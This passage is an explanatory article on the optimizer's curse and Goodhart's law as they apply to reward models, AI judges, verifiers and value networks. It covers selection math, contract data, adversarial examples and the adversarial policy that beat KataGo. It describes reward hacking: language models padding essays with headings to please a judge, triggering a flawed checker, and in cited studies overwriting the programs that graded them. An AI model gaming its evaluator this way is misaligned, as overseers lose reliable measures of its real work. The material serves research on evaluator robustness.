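# Random noise versus systematic and adversarially exploitable error in learned value estimates

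## What is the optimizer's curse, and what does it assume about error?

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option that looks best to turn out worse than it looked. It arises when someone scores several options imperfectly and picks the one with the highest score. This can happen even if the scores are not too high on average, because the top score tends to reflect both the option's actual value and an error in its favour, and the chooser gets only the actual value.

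Buying a kettle online can illustrate the optimizer's curse. Suppose a shopper is choosing among ten kettles. The true value of each kettle, V, is how well it will serve at home, and the value estimate, U, is its average review score. The error, U − V, is positive for a kettle whose few reviewers were easily pleased and negative for one whose score was pulled down by a single furious customer. The shopper sorts by score and buys the top kettle. Some of its lead over the other nine is probably luck with reviewers, which won't make it work any better at home. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) uses the same mechanism to explain slow checkout lanes and dull second dates.

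In machine learning, the reviewer is often a learned evaluator, a model trained on data to score options. A reward model, for example, learns from people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and then predicts how much they would like a new one. A value network estimates how promising a position in a game is, and an AI judge is a language model that grades other models' work. A verifier, such as an answer checker or a set of software tests, only accepts or rejects. Human judgement is slow and expensive, whereas a model can score thousands of candidates at little cost, which makes very strong search practical. Search here means any process that looks for options with high estimates. The simplest kind is best-of-K, which draws K candidates and keeps the one with the highest estimate. Other kinds climb the gradient of the score, or train a language model to produce answers that score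 well.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to turn a raw language model into an assistant, belongs to the last kind. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the reward in RLHF as a learned model that is at best correlated with quality, and reinforcement learning as a very strong optimizer. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a reward learned from data always contains some error. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* raises the resulting concern that a powerful optimizer of the proxy U will in effect seek out the places where U exceeds the true value V. The classical theory developed around a much milder case, in which an executive chooses among a few options using a consultant's report.

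### The theorem and its proof

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They used "true value" to mean what an analysis would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. The estimate comes from the analysis the firm can afford, perhaps a $50,000 study when working out the true value might cost millions. The true value is already an average over chance events, so an oil well that was an excellent bet can still come up dry. That kind of luck cancels out over many decisions, but the optimizer's curse does not.

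Smith and Winkler acknowledge two earlier accounts of the effect. In a 1974 note on capital budgeting, Brown observed that estimates for adopted projects will look over-optimistic in hindsight, because firms do not adopt projects with low estimates. (Brown's firms accept every project above a threshold, rather than only the best one.) In 1984, Harrison and March wrote of "postdecision surprise", the gap between a decision's estimated and actual results. In the winner's curse, a closely related effect in auction theory, the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, recalls publishing a similar analysis of decision trees with Rogard and Lu in 2007, independently of Smith and Winkler.

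The theorem assumes that every estimate is unbiased, meaning that for fixed true values, U averages to V for each option. Let b be the option with the highest true value and c the chosen option.

1. U(c) ≥ U(b), because the chooser took the highest estimate.
2. V(c) ≤ V(b), because b is truly best.
3. Therefore U(c) − V(c) ≥ U(b) − V(b), and the right-hand side averages to zero, because the estimate of b is unbiased.

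So the average shortfall of the chosen option's true value below its estimate, U(c) − V(c), is at least zero. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the proof in essentially this form. The proof relies on the fact that c is chosen by its score, while b is best whatever the scores are, so nothing selects for b's error. The average shortfall is zero only if both inequalities hold as equalities every time, which in practice means that the best option always gets the highest score.

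### How large the shortfall is

The proof shows the direction of the shortfall but not its size, which depends on further assumptions about the errors. Smith and Winkler's first examples take the simplest case, in which all options have the same true value and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The shortfall is then the expected value of the largest error, which is 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For thirty options it is about twice the standard deviation, according to a passage from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011).

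The growth is slow, and a short calculation explains why. Take any positive number s. The exponential of s times the largest error is one term in the sum of such exponentials over all n options, so it cannot exceed the sum. For a normal error with standard deviation σ, each term averages exp(s²σ²/2), and the sum averages n times that. Since the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials, taking logarithms gives

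expected largest error ≤ (log n)/s + sσ²/2.

Setting s = √(2 log n)/σ minimizes the right-hand side and gives a bound of σ√(2 log n), where log is the natural logarithm. Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, states this bound and notes that the errors need not be independent. If they are independent, the ratio of the true expected maximum error to the bound slowly approaches one as n grows. For σ = 1, the bound is 2.15 and the true value is 1.54 at ten options, while at 4,096 options the bound is 4.08 and the true value is about 3.63. With noise this well behaved, expected disappointment grows slowly with the number of options, since doubling the bound requires raising that number to the fourth power, for example from ten to ten thousand.

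The bound also covers options of unequal true value, since the chosen option's error can never exceed the largest error in the set. Equal true values are in fact the worst case for disappointment. Smith and Winkler examined three options whose true values lie a fixed distance apart, again with independent unit noise, and found that the shortfall shrinks as the distance grows. The figures in the 2006 paper were wrong, however. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the mistake to their simulation model, after Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants had drawn their attention to it. Some rows from the corrected table:

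| Distance between neighbouring true values | Shortfall as printed in 2006 | Corrected shortfall | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

According to the printed figures, a gap of one standard deviation between neighbouring options nearly eliminates the problem. The corrected figures show that, at that gap, the chooser picks the best option almost three times in four but still overestimates it by more than half a standard deviation on average. Ben-Haim's lecture notes reproduce the uncorrected column.

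### What the theorem needs and what the calculations add

The proof requires unbiased estimates, and strictly speaking only the truly best option's estimate has to be unbiased. It does not require independence, normal errors, equal standard deviations or any knowledge of how large the errors are. Readers can easily mistake features of the worked examples for conditions of the theorem, and they often do so with independence.

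Dependence between the errors does change the size of the shortfall. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two options of equal true value, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the chooser takes it. Both are too low the remaining one time in four, so the average shortfall is half the fixed amount. If the errors always agree, the two estimates are equal, so the chosen one is too high half the time and too low half the time, and the average shortfall is zero. If they always disagree, one estimate is always too high and gets chosen, so the shortfall is the whole fixed amount.

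In practice, estimates for different options often depend on the same inputs. Every plan for developing an oil field may rest on one figure for the oil in the ground, and an error in that figure raises or lowers the estimated value of all the plans together. Smith and Winkler therefore expect errors to be positively correlated in practice, and the curse to be milder than the calculation with independent errors suggests. The shared error can still make any single forecast badly wrong, but choosing among the plans does not make it worse.

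Unbiasedness is the demanding condition, because it has to hold for each option separately. In a randomized experiment, the sample mean for each treatment meets it by design. A learned evaluator has no such guarantee, since it can be right on average over the options it usually evaluates and still score one option too high every time. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model of treatment outcomes is accurate, the historical data come from random assignment and the analyst splits the sample. The treatment that the model ranks first still has a true outcome of zero, while its estimated outcome is at least half of the best attainable one. This happens because the model is misspecified, with the wrong shape in the region where the optimization leads.

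Even there, the chosen option is overestimated by at least as much as the best option is, because the inequality in the third line of the proof holds for any errors. But this is only a lower bound on the overestimate. The upper bound, σ√(2 log n), assumes that every option has normal errors centred on zero, and it no longer applies without that assumption.

### Disappointment and wrong choices

Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate can be disappointed without having chosen badly. When three options all have a true value of zero, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average, but no other choice would have been better. A comment on the LessWrong post *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* uses this example to argue against the idea that people who optimize end up worse off than people who don't. Gelman likewise describes the curse as a problem with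 the over-optimistic estimate, not with the decision.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, make the relation exact. They study firms that test several versions of a product or message on random groups of customers and deploy the winner. In the notation used here, their identity reads

U(c) − V(c) = [U(c) − V(b)] + [V(b) − V(c)].

The left-hand side is the disappointment. The first bracket is how much the winning estimate exceeds the true value of the best option, and the second is regret, the value lost by not choosing that option. Suppose the winning version has an estimated value of 10 and a true value of 7, while the best version has a true value of 8. The firm's disappointment is 3, of which only 1 is regret.

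Both brackets average to zero or more, so average disappointment cannot be smaller than average regret. With neighbouring true values one unit apart, the chooser misses the best option 27% of the time and loses at least one unit each time it does. Average regret is therefore at least 0.27, so the average disappointment of 0.22 printed in the table was impossible. About half or more of the corrected 0.54 is real loss.

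If the noise is equal across options, a cleverer selection rule could not have avoided some of that loss without outside knowledge. Bahadur (1950), in *On a Problem in the Theory of k Populations*, proved that for normal populations with a common variance and equal sample sizes, no impartial rule (one that does not favour an option for its label) does better than always selecting the population with the highest sample mean, whatever the true means are. The selected option may still not be the best one. From their simulations, Berman and colleagues also recommended choosing the treatment with the highest estimate to keep regret low wherever the treatments truly differed. When the treatments were similar, cross-fitting, which picks the winner on one part of the data and estimates its value on another, gave a less biased forecast of how well the winner would do.

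When some estimates are noisier than others, picking the highest can also lead to a worse choice. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One label says 50 and is almost exactly right. The other nine labels range from 36 to 60 and can be off by up to twenty coins either way. Someone who picks the highest estimate takes the box marked 60. All nine noisy boxes hold 45 coins, so the chooser gets 15 fewer than estimated and 5 fewer than the accurately labelled box would have given. A box with a noisier estimate is more likely to rank first by accident, so the ranking favours the options about which the chooser knows least. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that pulls each estimate towards a prior average, with a stronger pull on noisier estimates. It can therefore change the choice as well as the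 forecast.

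## What makes an error random, systematic or exploitable?

An AI judge that grades essays may give the same essay a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next, because language models choose their words partly at random. It may also give an extra point to every essay with headings, on every run. If a language model trains against this judge, and adding headings raises the grade more easily than improving the argument does, the model's essays will fill up with headings.

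The varying grade is random noise. It changes with each evaluation and does not depend on any feature of the option once the option's true value is fixed. The extra point is systematic error because it depends on the option, so it recurs whenever the judge scores that option again. It becomes exploitable error when the search being used can reach the overestimated options and gains more from them than from real improvement.

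*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) separates random from systematic verifier error in much the same way. Random noise flips a verdict with a fixed probability, whatever the answer contains, so the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection stay constant throughout training. With systematic error, these rates can change because a model can learn to produce or avoid whatever triggers the mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, adopts this distinction. It calls a systematic false positive (a wrong answer that the verifier accepts) exploitable when the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

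Many evaluators make both kinds of error at once. The score of an option x is then

U(x) = V(x) + b(x) + e,

where b(x) is the average error over many evaluations of x, and e is the part that changes from one evaluation to the next. Scoring the same option repeatedly reveals the size of e and also reduces it, since averaging m scores divides its standard deviation by √m. After a hundred gradings of one essay, noise of one point has shrunk to a tenth of a point, while the bonus for headings is as large as ever.

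Repeated scoring cannot reveal b(x), because the average score also includes V(x). Finding b(x) requires knowing the true value of some options, or changing a feature that shouldn't matter and checking whether the score changes, for example by removing the headings from an essay and grading it again.

Whether an error is exploitable depends on the search as well as the evaluator. Egashira and colleagues built a checker for arithmetic problems that accepted any answer containing the word "python". Training against it ruined three models, but a fourth never produced the word and trained as if the checker had no flaw. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this result for policy-gradient training, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In this setting, an error does little harm if the model initially rarely produces the affected output, or if the output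 scores low despite the error.

Whether an error is exploitable also depends on how much it can raise the score compared with real improvements. If a judge adds a tenth of a point for headings and two points for a sound argument, it will mostly reward sound arguments, at least until the arguments are about as good as the model can make them. After that, adding headings may be the only easy way left to raise the score, so an error that had little effect early in a search can become exploitable later.

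The definition covers only overestimates because a search moves towards options that score too high and away from options that score too low. Underestimates can make it miss good options, but they do not lead it to bad ones. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reports that, in models trained on rewards they gave themselves, wrongly rewarding bad answers did much more damage than wrongly penalizing good ones, even when the total amount of error was the same.

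| Error | Does it change on re-evaluation? | Does it depend on the option's features? | Can the search reach it and gain by it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Yes | No | No, the gain disappears on a second look |
| Constant offset | No | No | No, every option gains equally |
| Systematic error out of reach | No | Yes | No |
| Exploitable error | No | Yes | Yes |

### Constant and uneven offsets

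An evaluator that scores every option half a point too high makes a systematic error that changes neither the ranking nor the choice. In *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) consider such an offset when all options have equal true value and the noise has a standard deviation of one. The offset adds 0.5 to the disappointment that selection causes. With ten options the total is 2.04, and selection accounts for about 75% of it. Subtracting 0.5 from every estimate would remove the offset without changing which option is chosen. The offset can change the decision when choosing nothing is also possible, because it can lift a worthless option over a fixed threshold.

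Offsets that differ between groups of options can change which option is chosen, and removing them sometimes leads to a worse choice. In another of Vilkkumaa and Liesiö's examples, ten options vary widely in true value, and their estimates are 2 points too high but otherwise fairly accurate. Ten more options have true values close to one another, and their estimates are almost unbiased but extremely noisy. The best option is probably in the accurate group, but the noisy group is much more likely to produce the highest estimate. The offset of 2 partly compensates for this, so removing it lowers the average true value of the chosen option by about 0.40.

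### Two meanings of "correlated error"

People use "correlated error" for two situations with very different consequences. Suppose several reviewers score the same ten kettles. If one reviewer is in a good mood and scores all ten too high, her errors are correlated across options. If all the reviewers like chrome and so score the one chrome kettle too high, their errors are correlated across evaluators.

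Correlation across options weakens the optimizer's curse, as Smith and Winkler showed with two options, and for normal errors the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose every error has standard deviation σ and any two errors have correlation r, which is zero or more. The error of option i then behaves like

σ√r · Z + σ√(1 − r) · Eᵢ,

where Z is a single standard normal draw that all the options have in common and Eᵢ is a separate draw for each option. Z raises or lowers every estimate by the same amount, so it cannot affect which option comes first, and it averages to zero. Only the second term takes part in the selection. For options of equal true value, the shortfall is therefore √(1 − r) times what it would be with independent errors. With r = 0.75 the factor is √0.25 = 0.5, so for three options the shortfall drops from 0.85 to about 0.42 standard deviations.

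Correlation between the errors also improves the choice. For three options one standard deviation apart, with independent errors, Smith and Winkler's corrected table gives a shortfall of 0.54 and a 73% chance of picking the best. With r = 0.75, the noise that affects the ranking is half as large, which is equivalent to placing the options two standard deviations apart. For that spacing, the table gives a 92% chance of picking the best and a shortfall of 0.21, which must be halved to about 0.1 because the noise is half as large. Correlation between the options' true values has the opposite effect, as Vilkkumaa and Liesiö note, because options of similar value are harder to tell apart.

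Averaging the scores of several evaluators reduces the errors that differ between them but not the error they share. If nine reviewers all like chrome, adding a tenth who also likes it helps very little. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges are worth only about two independent votes, so a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence than it looks.

### When a fixed error behaves like noise

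A trained reward model or value network usually gives the same score each time it evaluates the same option. When it does, all of its error is systematic, and the random term e is zero. The theory of random noise can still describe best-of-K selection.

Suppose someone draws K answers from a language model without consulting the reward model, then keeps the answer with the highest score. The error b(x) is a fixed function, but the answers are random, so their errors are random too. If those errors are normal with mean zero and unrelated to true value, the bound σ√(2 log K) applies as it does to fresh noise. Similarly, the odds in a lottery are the same whether the organizers pick the winning numbers before or after people buy tickets, as long as nobody can find out the numbers.

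A search that follows the score can find large errors that blind sampling would almost never reach. In a simple model, d numbers describe each option, and blind sampling draws each number from a standard normal distribution. The error is a weighted sum of these numbers, with standard deviation σ over blind draws. The best of a million draws has an expected error of at most about 5.3σ. But an option that lies in the direction in which the error increases fastest, at the same distance from the centre as a typical draw, has an error of σ√d, which is 100σ when d = 10,000. Blind sampling would need at least e⁵⁰⁰⁰ draws, a number with more than two thousand digits, for the best draw to have an expected error that large.

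When noise is drawn again at each evaluation, a search has no pattern of errors to follow, because neighbouring options get unrelated errors and evaluating the same option again produces a different error.

Real searches climb U because they cannot measure the error separately. Suppose the true value is also a weighted sum, with standard deviation s, and its direction of increase is at right angles to the error's. Climbing U then raises true value and error in the ratio s² to σ². If the error is twice as steep as the true value, it accounts for four fifths of the apparent gain. The true value still rises in this model, but it can fall if the features that inflate the score also make the option worse.

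A comment on the blog post *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* similarly contrasts the winner's curse with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a neural network. The winner's curse needs only a large number of noisy data points, while adversarial examples depend on an input with many dimensions to adjust. The comment adds that picking the best of n points is already a primitive kind of evolutionary search. A single round of blind draws does not build on the errors it finds. But if someone varies the winner, scores the variants and repeats the process, each round starts from the errors selected in the last one, and the search begins to follow the error as gradient ascent would.

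### Goodhart's law and its variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody uses them for control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, combined this with the optimizer's curse and called the result "Goodhart's curse". According to *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, the curse is that neutrally optimizing a proxy U for the true value V "seeks out upward divergence of U from V". "Neutrally" here means that the optimizer only looks for high values of U and isn't trying to deceive anyone.

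Scott Garrabrant, who wrote that post, later replaced its three levels with four types. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a simple model of each type.

Regressional Goodhart is the optimizer's curse under random noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. The blog post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that it is hardly an instance of Goodhart's law. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, but if seven-foot players are better on average than players of 6′3″, height is still a decent measure among the very tall.

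Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the proxy into a region where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Someone may have fitted too simple a curve to ordinary cases, or the relation itself may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* gives a small example without noise. The proxy U is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 1000, and the goal V equals U, except that V is 0 when U is 1000. Someone who draws ten values of U and keeps the highest gets 1000 about 1% of the time. With a thousand draws, this rises to 63%.

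Causal Goodhart occurs when the chooser's intervention changes the relation between proxy and goal. A company that picks a windy area and fills it with windmills may slow the wind it was counting on. The intervention can also set the measure directly, as when a teacher changes the grades. In much the same way, language models in studies listed by Gupta and Joshi learned to overwrite the programs that graded them.

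Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. For example, if a company pays a programmer per line of code, the programmer may write a script that generates useless lines.

"Adversarial" therefore has a narrower meaning in the taxonomy than in "adversarial example". The taxonomy's adversarial type requires a second agent with its own goals, while the other types describe statistical or causal relations. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* points out this inconsistency. Manheim replied that every failure involving several agents is also a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. His paper with Garrabrant takes a similar view, since its second agent does damage by producing or worsening effects of the other three types.

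A gradient climber that only maximizes a score can thus arrive at the same kind of overvalued option as a dishonest employee. An error counts as "exploitable" here if the search can reach it and gain by it, so the term covers both cases. Intent can still make matters worse, because an agent who knows in advance which measure the chooser will use can prepare options to suit it, as in one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models.

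### Highway contracts, a case with little search

It is hard to measure how much real-world disappointment comes from systematic error and how much from selection, because nobody learns the true value of the options they turned down. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö estimated both shares for 5,610 highway contracts from 2000 to 2014. Caltrans, California's transport department, awards these contracts by sealed bid, and it chose the lowest bid in 86% of cases. The bid serves as an estimate of cost and the final payment as the true cost, so disappointment appears as an overrun. The winning bids totaled $24.88 billion and the final payments $27.65 billion, an overrun of $2.77 billion, or 11%.

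Comparing the winning bids with the final costs cannot separate systematic bias from the effect of selection. In a simulation where bias caused 44% of the disappointment, a standard regression on the winners alone estimated bias's share at 100%. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö therefore began with the 131 projects that received only one bid, where no selection took place and the average gap between bid and cost measures bias alone. The gap implied that bids were too low by a constant factor and that raising each one by 2.7% would correct them. Across all the projects, this correction removes $0.67 billion of the overrun, or about 24%, without changing which bid is lowest.

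Vilkkumaa and Liesiö next used the spread of bids on each project to estimate how much the contractors' true costs differed, and pulled each bid towards its project's average accordingly. This removed another $1.85 billion, or 67% of the overrun, which they attribute to selection. The remaining 9% is unexplained. Caltrans could not have made this correction when it awarded the contracts, because the calculation uses costs that only became known later. But its engineers had estimated each project's cost, and using their estimates in place of the project averages would have cut the overrun to $0.63 billion.

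The 24% figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 45%. The model also treats the errors in rival bids as independent, which they probably weren't. Every contractor on a project multiplies its prices by the same Caltrans quantity estimates, so if the engineers underestimate the asphalt, all the bids come out too low. Errors correlated across options in this way reduce the effect of selection, so the 67% may be too high.

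Even so, selection probably caused most of the damage, partly because Caltrans chose only among the bids it received. The median project attracted five bids, and none attracted more than 33. Caltrans did not generate thousands of candidate bids and keep adjusting them to lower the total.

The contractors did have a way to exploit the scoring. Suppose Caltrans expects a job to need 1,000 units each of asphalt and gravel, while a contractor correctly expects 1,200 of asphalt and 800 of gravel. If the contractor charges $100 a unit for each, the bid and the final payment are both $200,000. If it charges $150 for asphalt and $50 for gravel, the bid is still $200,000, but the payment rises to $220,000. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö cite evidence that contractors do skew their prices like this, though Caltrans can reject a bid whose prices are highly unbalanced. A contractor who expects no rivals has less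 reason to skew its prices, because it can bid higher instead. The 131 single-bid projects may therefore give too low an estimate of how much skewed prices added to the overrun on other projects.

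## How can an evaluator be accurate on average and still be exploitable?

Suppose a reward model scores nearly every answer to within a tenth of a point, but overrates one answer in a million by ten points. Those rare answers add only 0.00001 to its average error, and a test on 10,000 random answers has about a 1% chance of including one. The model is excellent for scoring randomly chosen answers, but a search for the highest score that can reach the overrated answers will probably return one of them, because few accurately scored answers can outscore one with a ten-point bonus.

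Test accuracy is an average over the options in the test set, but a search concentrates on the options that score highest, where the evaluator's error can be much larger than average. When options have many adjustable features, the search can add up many small errors. It can also move to options unlike any in the test set.

### Chosen steps and random steps

Take an option that d numbers describe, and change it by a small step of length h. Let b be the evaluator's systematic error and g the gradient of b, a vector that points in the direction in which the error rises fastest and whose length |g| is the rate of that rise. If the step makes an angle θ with the gradient, then

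change in b ≈ h |g| cos θ.

A step along the gradient has cos θ = 1, so it changes the error by h|g|. For a step in a random direction, cos θ is the component of a random unit vector along the gradient. The squares of the vector's d components add up to one, and every direction is equally likely, so each square averages 1/d. So cos θ is typically about 1/√d in size, and the error changes by about h|g|/√d, upwards as often as downwards.

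With d = 10,000, the chosen step changes the error 100 times as much as the random one. If random edits to an option typically shift the error by 0.01 points, an edit of the same size in the worst direction shifts it by 1 point. Someone who tests the evaluator only with random edits will conclude that it is very stable.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how tiny changes to thousands of pixels can fool an image classifier. If every pixel changes slightly in whichever direction raises the score, the total effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Changes with random signs mostly cancel, so their total effect grows only with the square root of that number. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting each pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction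 raised the error rate to 99%, although people could still read the digits.

Training on random noise did little to protect a neural network against adversarially altered images. In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network with no special training misclassified 89.4% of these images. Two networks of the same kind, trained on images with random noise no larger than the adversarial changes, still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%.

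Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the square-root rule for a wider class of models. They found that an image must move about √d times as far in a random direction as in the best-chosen one before the classifier changes its label. If a search can choose freely within m randomly selected dimensions but cannot move in the others, it needs a step √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted search would. A search that controls only 1% of the dimensions needs a step just ten times as long, however large d is. With 10,000 dimensions, control over 100 of them makes a step ten times as effective as a random one. A language model that can vary only the layout and tone of its answers may therefore have enough freedom to exploit a judge.

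The linear formula holds only while the gradient stays roughly constant. Over longer steps the gradient changes direction and size, so its value at the starting point no longer predicts the largest reachable error. Fawzi and colleagues' analysis requires the boundary between two labels to be nearly flat, and for random steps the curvature it allows shrinks in proportion to 1/d, though their estimates matched the image networks they tested. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are more non-linear along the directions that adversarial attacks use than along random ones, which contradicts Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. High dimension is enough to make a linear model exploitable, but real networks apparently have further weaknesses that the linear model leaves out.

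Text also can't be adjusted by arbitrarily small amounts, because a word either changes or stays the same. A model that rewrites an essay therefore has to raise its score by repeatedly trying edits and keeping the ones that score higher.

### Accuracy on the wrong options

A test set provides almost no information about an evaluator's error on options that rarely occur in it. If the evaluator learned from similar data, its training also did little to keep that error small. A search that uses the scores to decide what to propose next can end up proposing exactly these options.

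*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves an upper limit on overestimation for best-of-K with a fixed source of candidates. The limit grows with √(log K), much like the bound for random noise. It also covers a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if, given everything the search has seen so far, each new candidate's error still averages zero and is no more prone to extremes. The judge that overrates headings violates this condition, because once a few essays with headings have scored well, the next essay's error is predictably positive.

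Even when all the options are ordinary, an evaluator's overall accuracy can overstate how well it chooses between answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested an AI judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. Each prompt had four serious answers with reference scores for quality. The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all prompts and answers, which many teams would accept, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. When the judge picked the best of the four, it achieved 21% of the improvement over a random pick that perfect selection would have given. It found the best answer 31.6% of the time, against 25% by chance.

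The overall figure is higher because some prompts get better answers than others from every model, and the judge can tell which prompts those are. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. From these shares one can work out how much the ranking of answers within a prompt adds to the overall correlation:

0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) ≈ 0.06.

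The other 0.41 comes from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Squaring 0.27 gives about 0.07, so differences in quality account for only about 7% of the variation in the judge's scores within a prompt. Much of the rest is error that a search could select for.

Easy comparisons inflate the overall correlation further. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, it rose to 0.82, though the judge was no better at telling the serious answers apart. Rescaling several judges' scores to fit the reference scores better, without changing their order, also raised the overall correlation, by about 23% on average, but had almost no effect on the choices.

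Five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts all showed the same gap, in varying degrees:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

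Part of the loss in the main test came from coarse scoring. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and two thirds of answer pairs tied. In a test on pairs, asking it directly which answer was better raised the share of possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. But in stricter best-of-four tests that accounted for the resources each comparison used, the direct method did worse than ordinary scoring.

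Landesberg's judges still chose better than chance, so their weakness limited the improvement in the answers but did not make them worse. The experiment involved a single choice among four existing answers and did not train a model against the judge. The reference scores also only approximate quality.

### Mistakes that are harder to spot

The options an evaluator scores also change when the model that produces them improves. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then had each model check the solutions of all 15 without an answer key. As a verifier, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, and 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The study used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong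 solution, so the stronger model's mistakes did not come from a harder set of problems.

The weak model's wrong solutions often contained contradictions and other surface mistakes. When the strong model was wrong, it tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Zhou and colleagues also used a second AI judge to look for surface mistakes in a large sample of solutions, and it found fewer in those from more capable models.

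This makes the verifier less useful for the strong model. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct solutions from either model, and that the weak model is right half the time and the strong one 80% of the time. Filtering reduces the share of wrong solutions from 50% to 25% for the weak model, but only from 20% to 18% for the strong one. In the actual experiments, verification also helped weak and middling models most. A better verifier made little difference for strong models, for which GPT-4o was hardly more useful than the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

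None of these models had trained against the verifier. Training against it would favour the wrong solutions it accepts, so its false positive rate could rise further. Gupta and Joshi, who cite the result in their survey, warn that tests on a fixed set of answers may understate the problem, but add that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning. They also cite experiments that deliberately searched for a judge's mistakes, in which the worst inputs had false positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset.

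### How a weak player beat KataGo

Go is an unusually clear case because the rules decide who has won, without relying on human opinions of quality. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and serves as a value network, and it learned to do both through games KataGo played against itself.

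Before it moves, KataGo normally looks ahead by playing out possible continuations and scoring the resulting positions with the value network. The number of visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move, measures how much it looks ahead. Wang and colleagues estimate that without look-ahead KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that beyond about 128 visits it plays better than any human.

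Wang and colleagues trained a second program to beat one fixed version of KataGo. This opponent could query KataGo's network for its move in any position but had no access to the network's weights. It began with random play, then trained against progressively stronger versions of KataGo with increasing look-ahead.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first opponent created positions in which KataGo passed too early and lost on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without look-ahead. In a sample of 250 of these games, the value network put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only 1.2% of them. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing, the opponent lost every game.

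They repeated the training against the version with the new rule. This took about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo itself, and it produced an opponent with an entirely different strategy. It also beat the original KataGo, without the extra rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
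| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

The opponent is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level on a public Go server after more than 2,300 games. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals. It can't be winning by playing better Go, because amateurs beat it.

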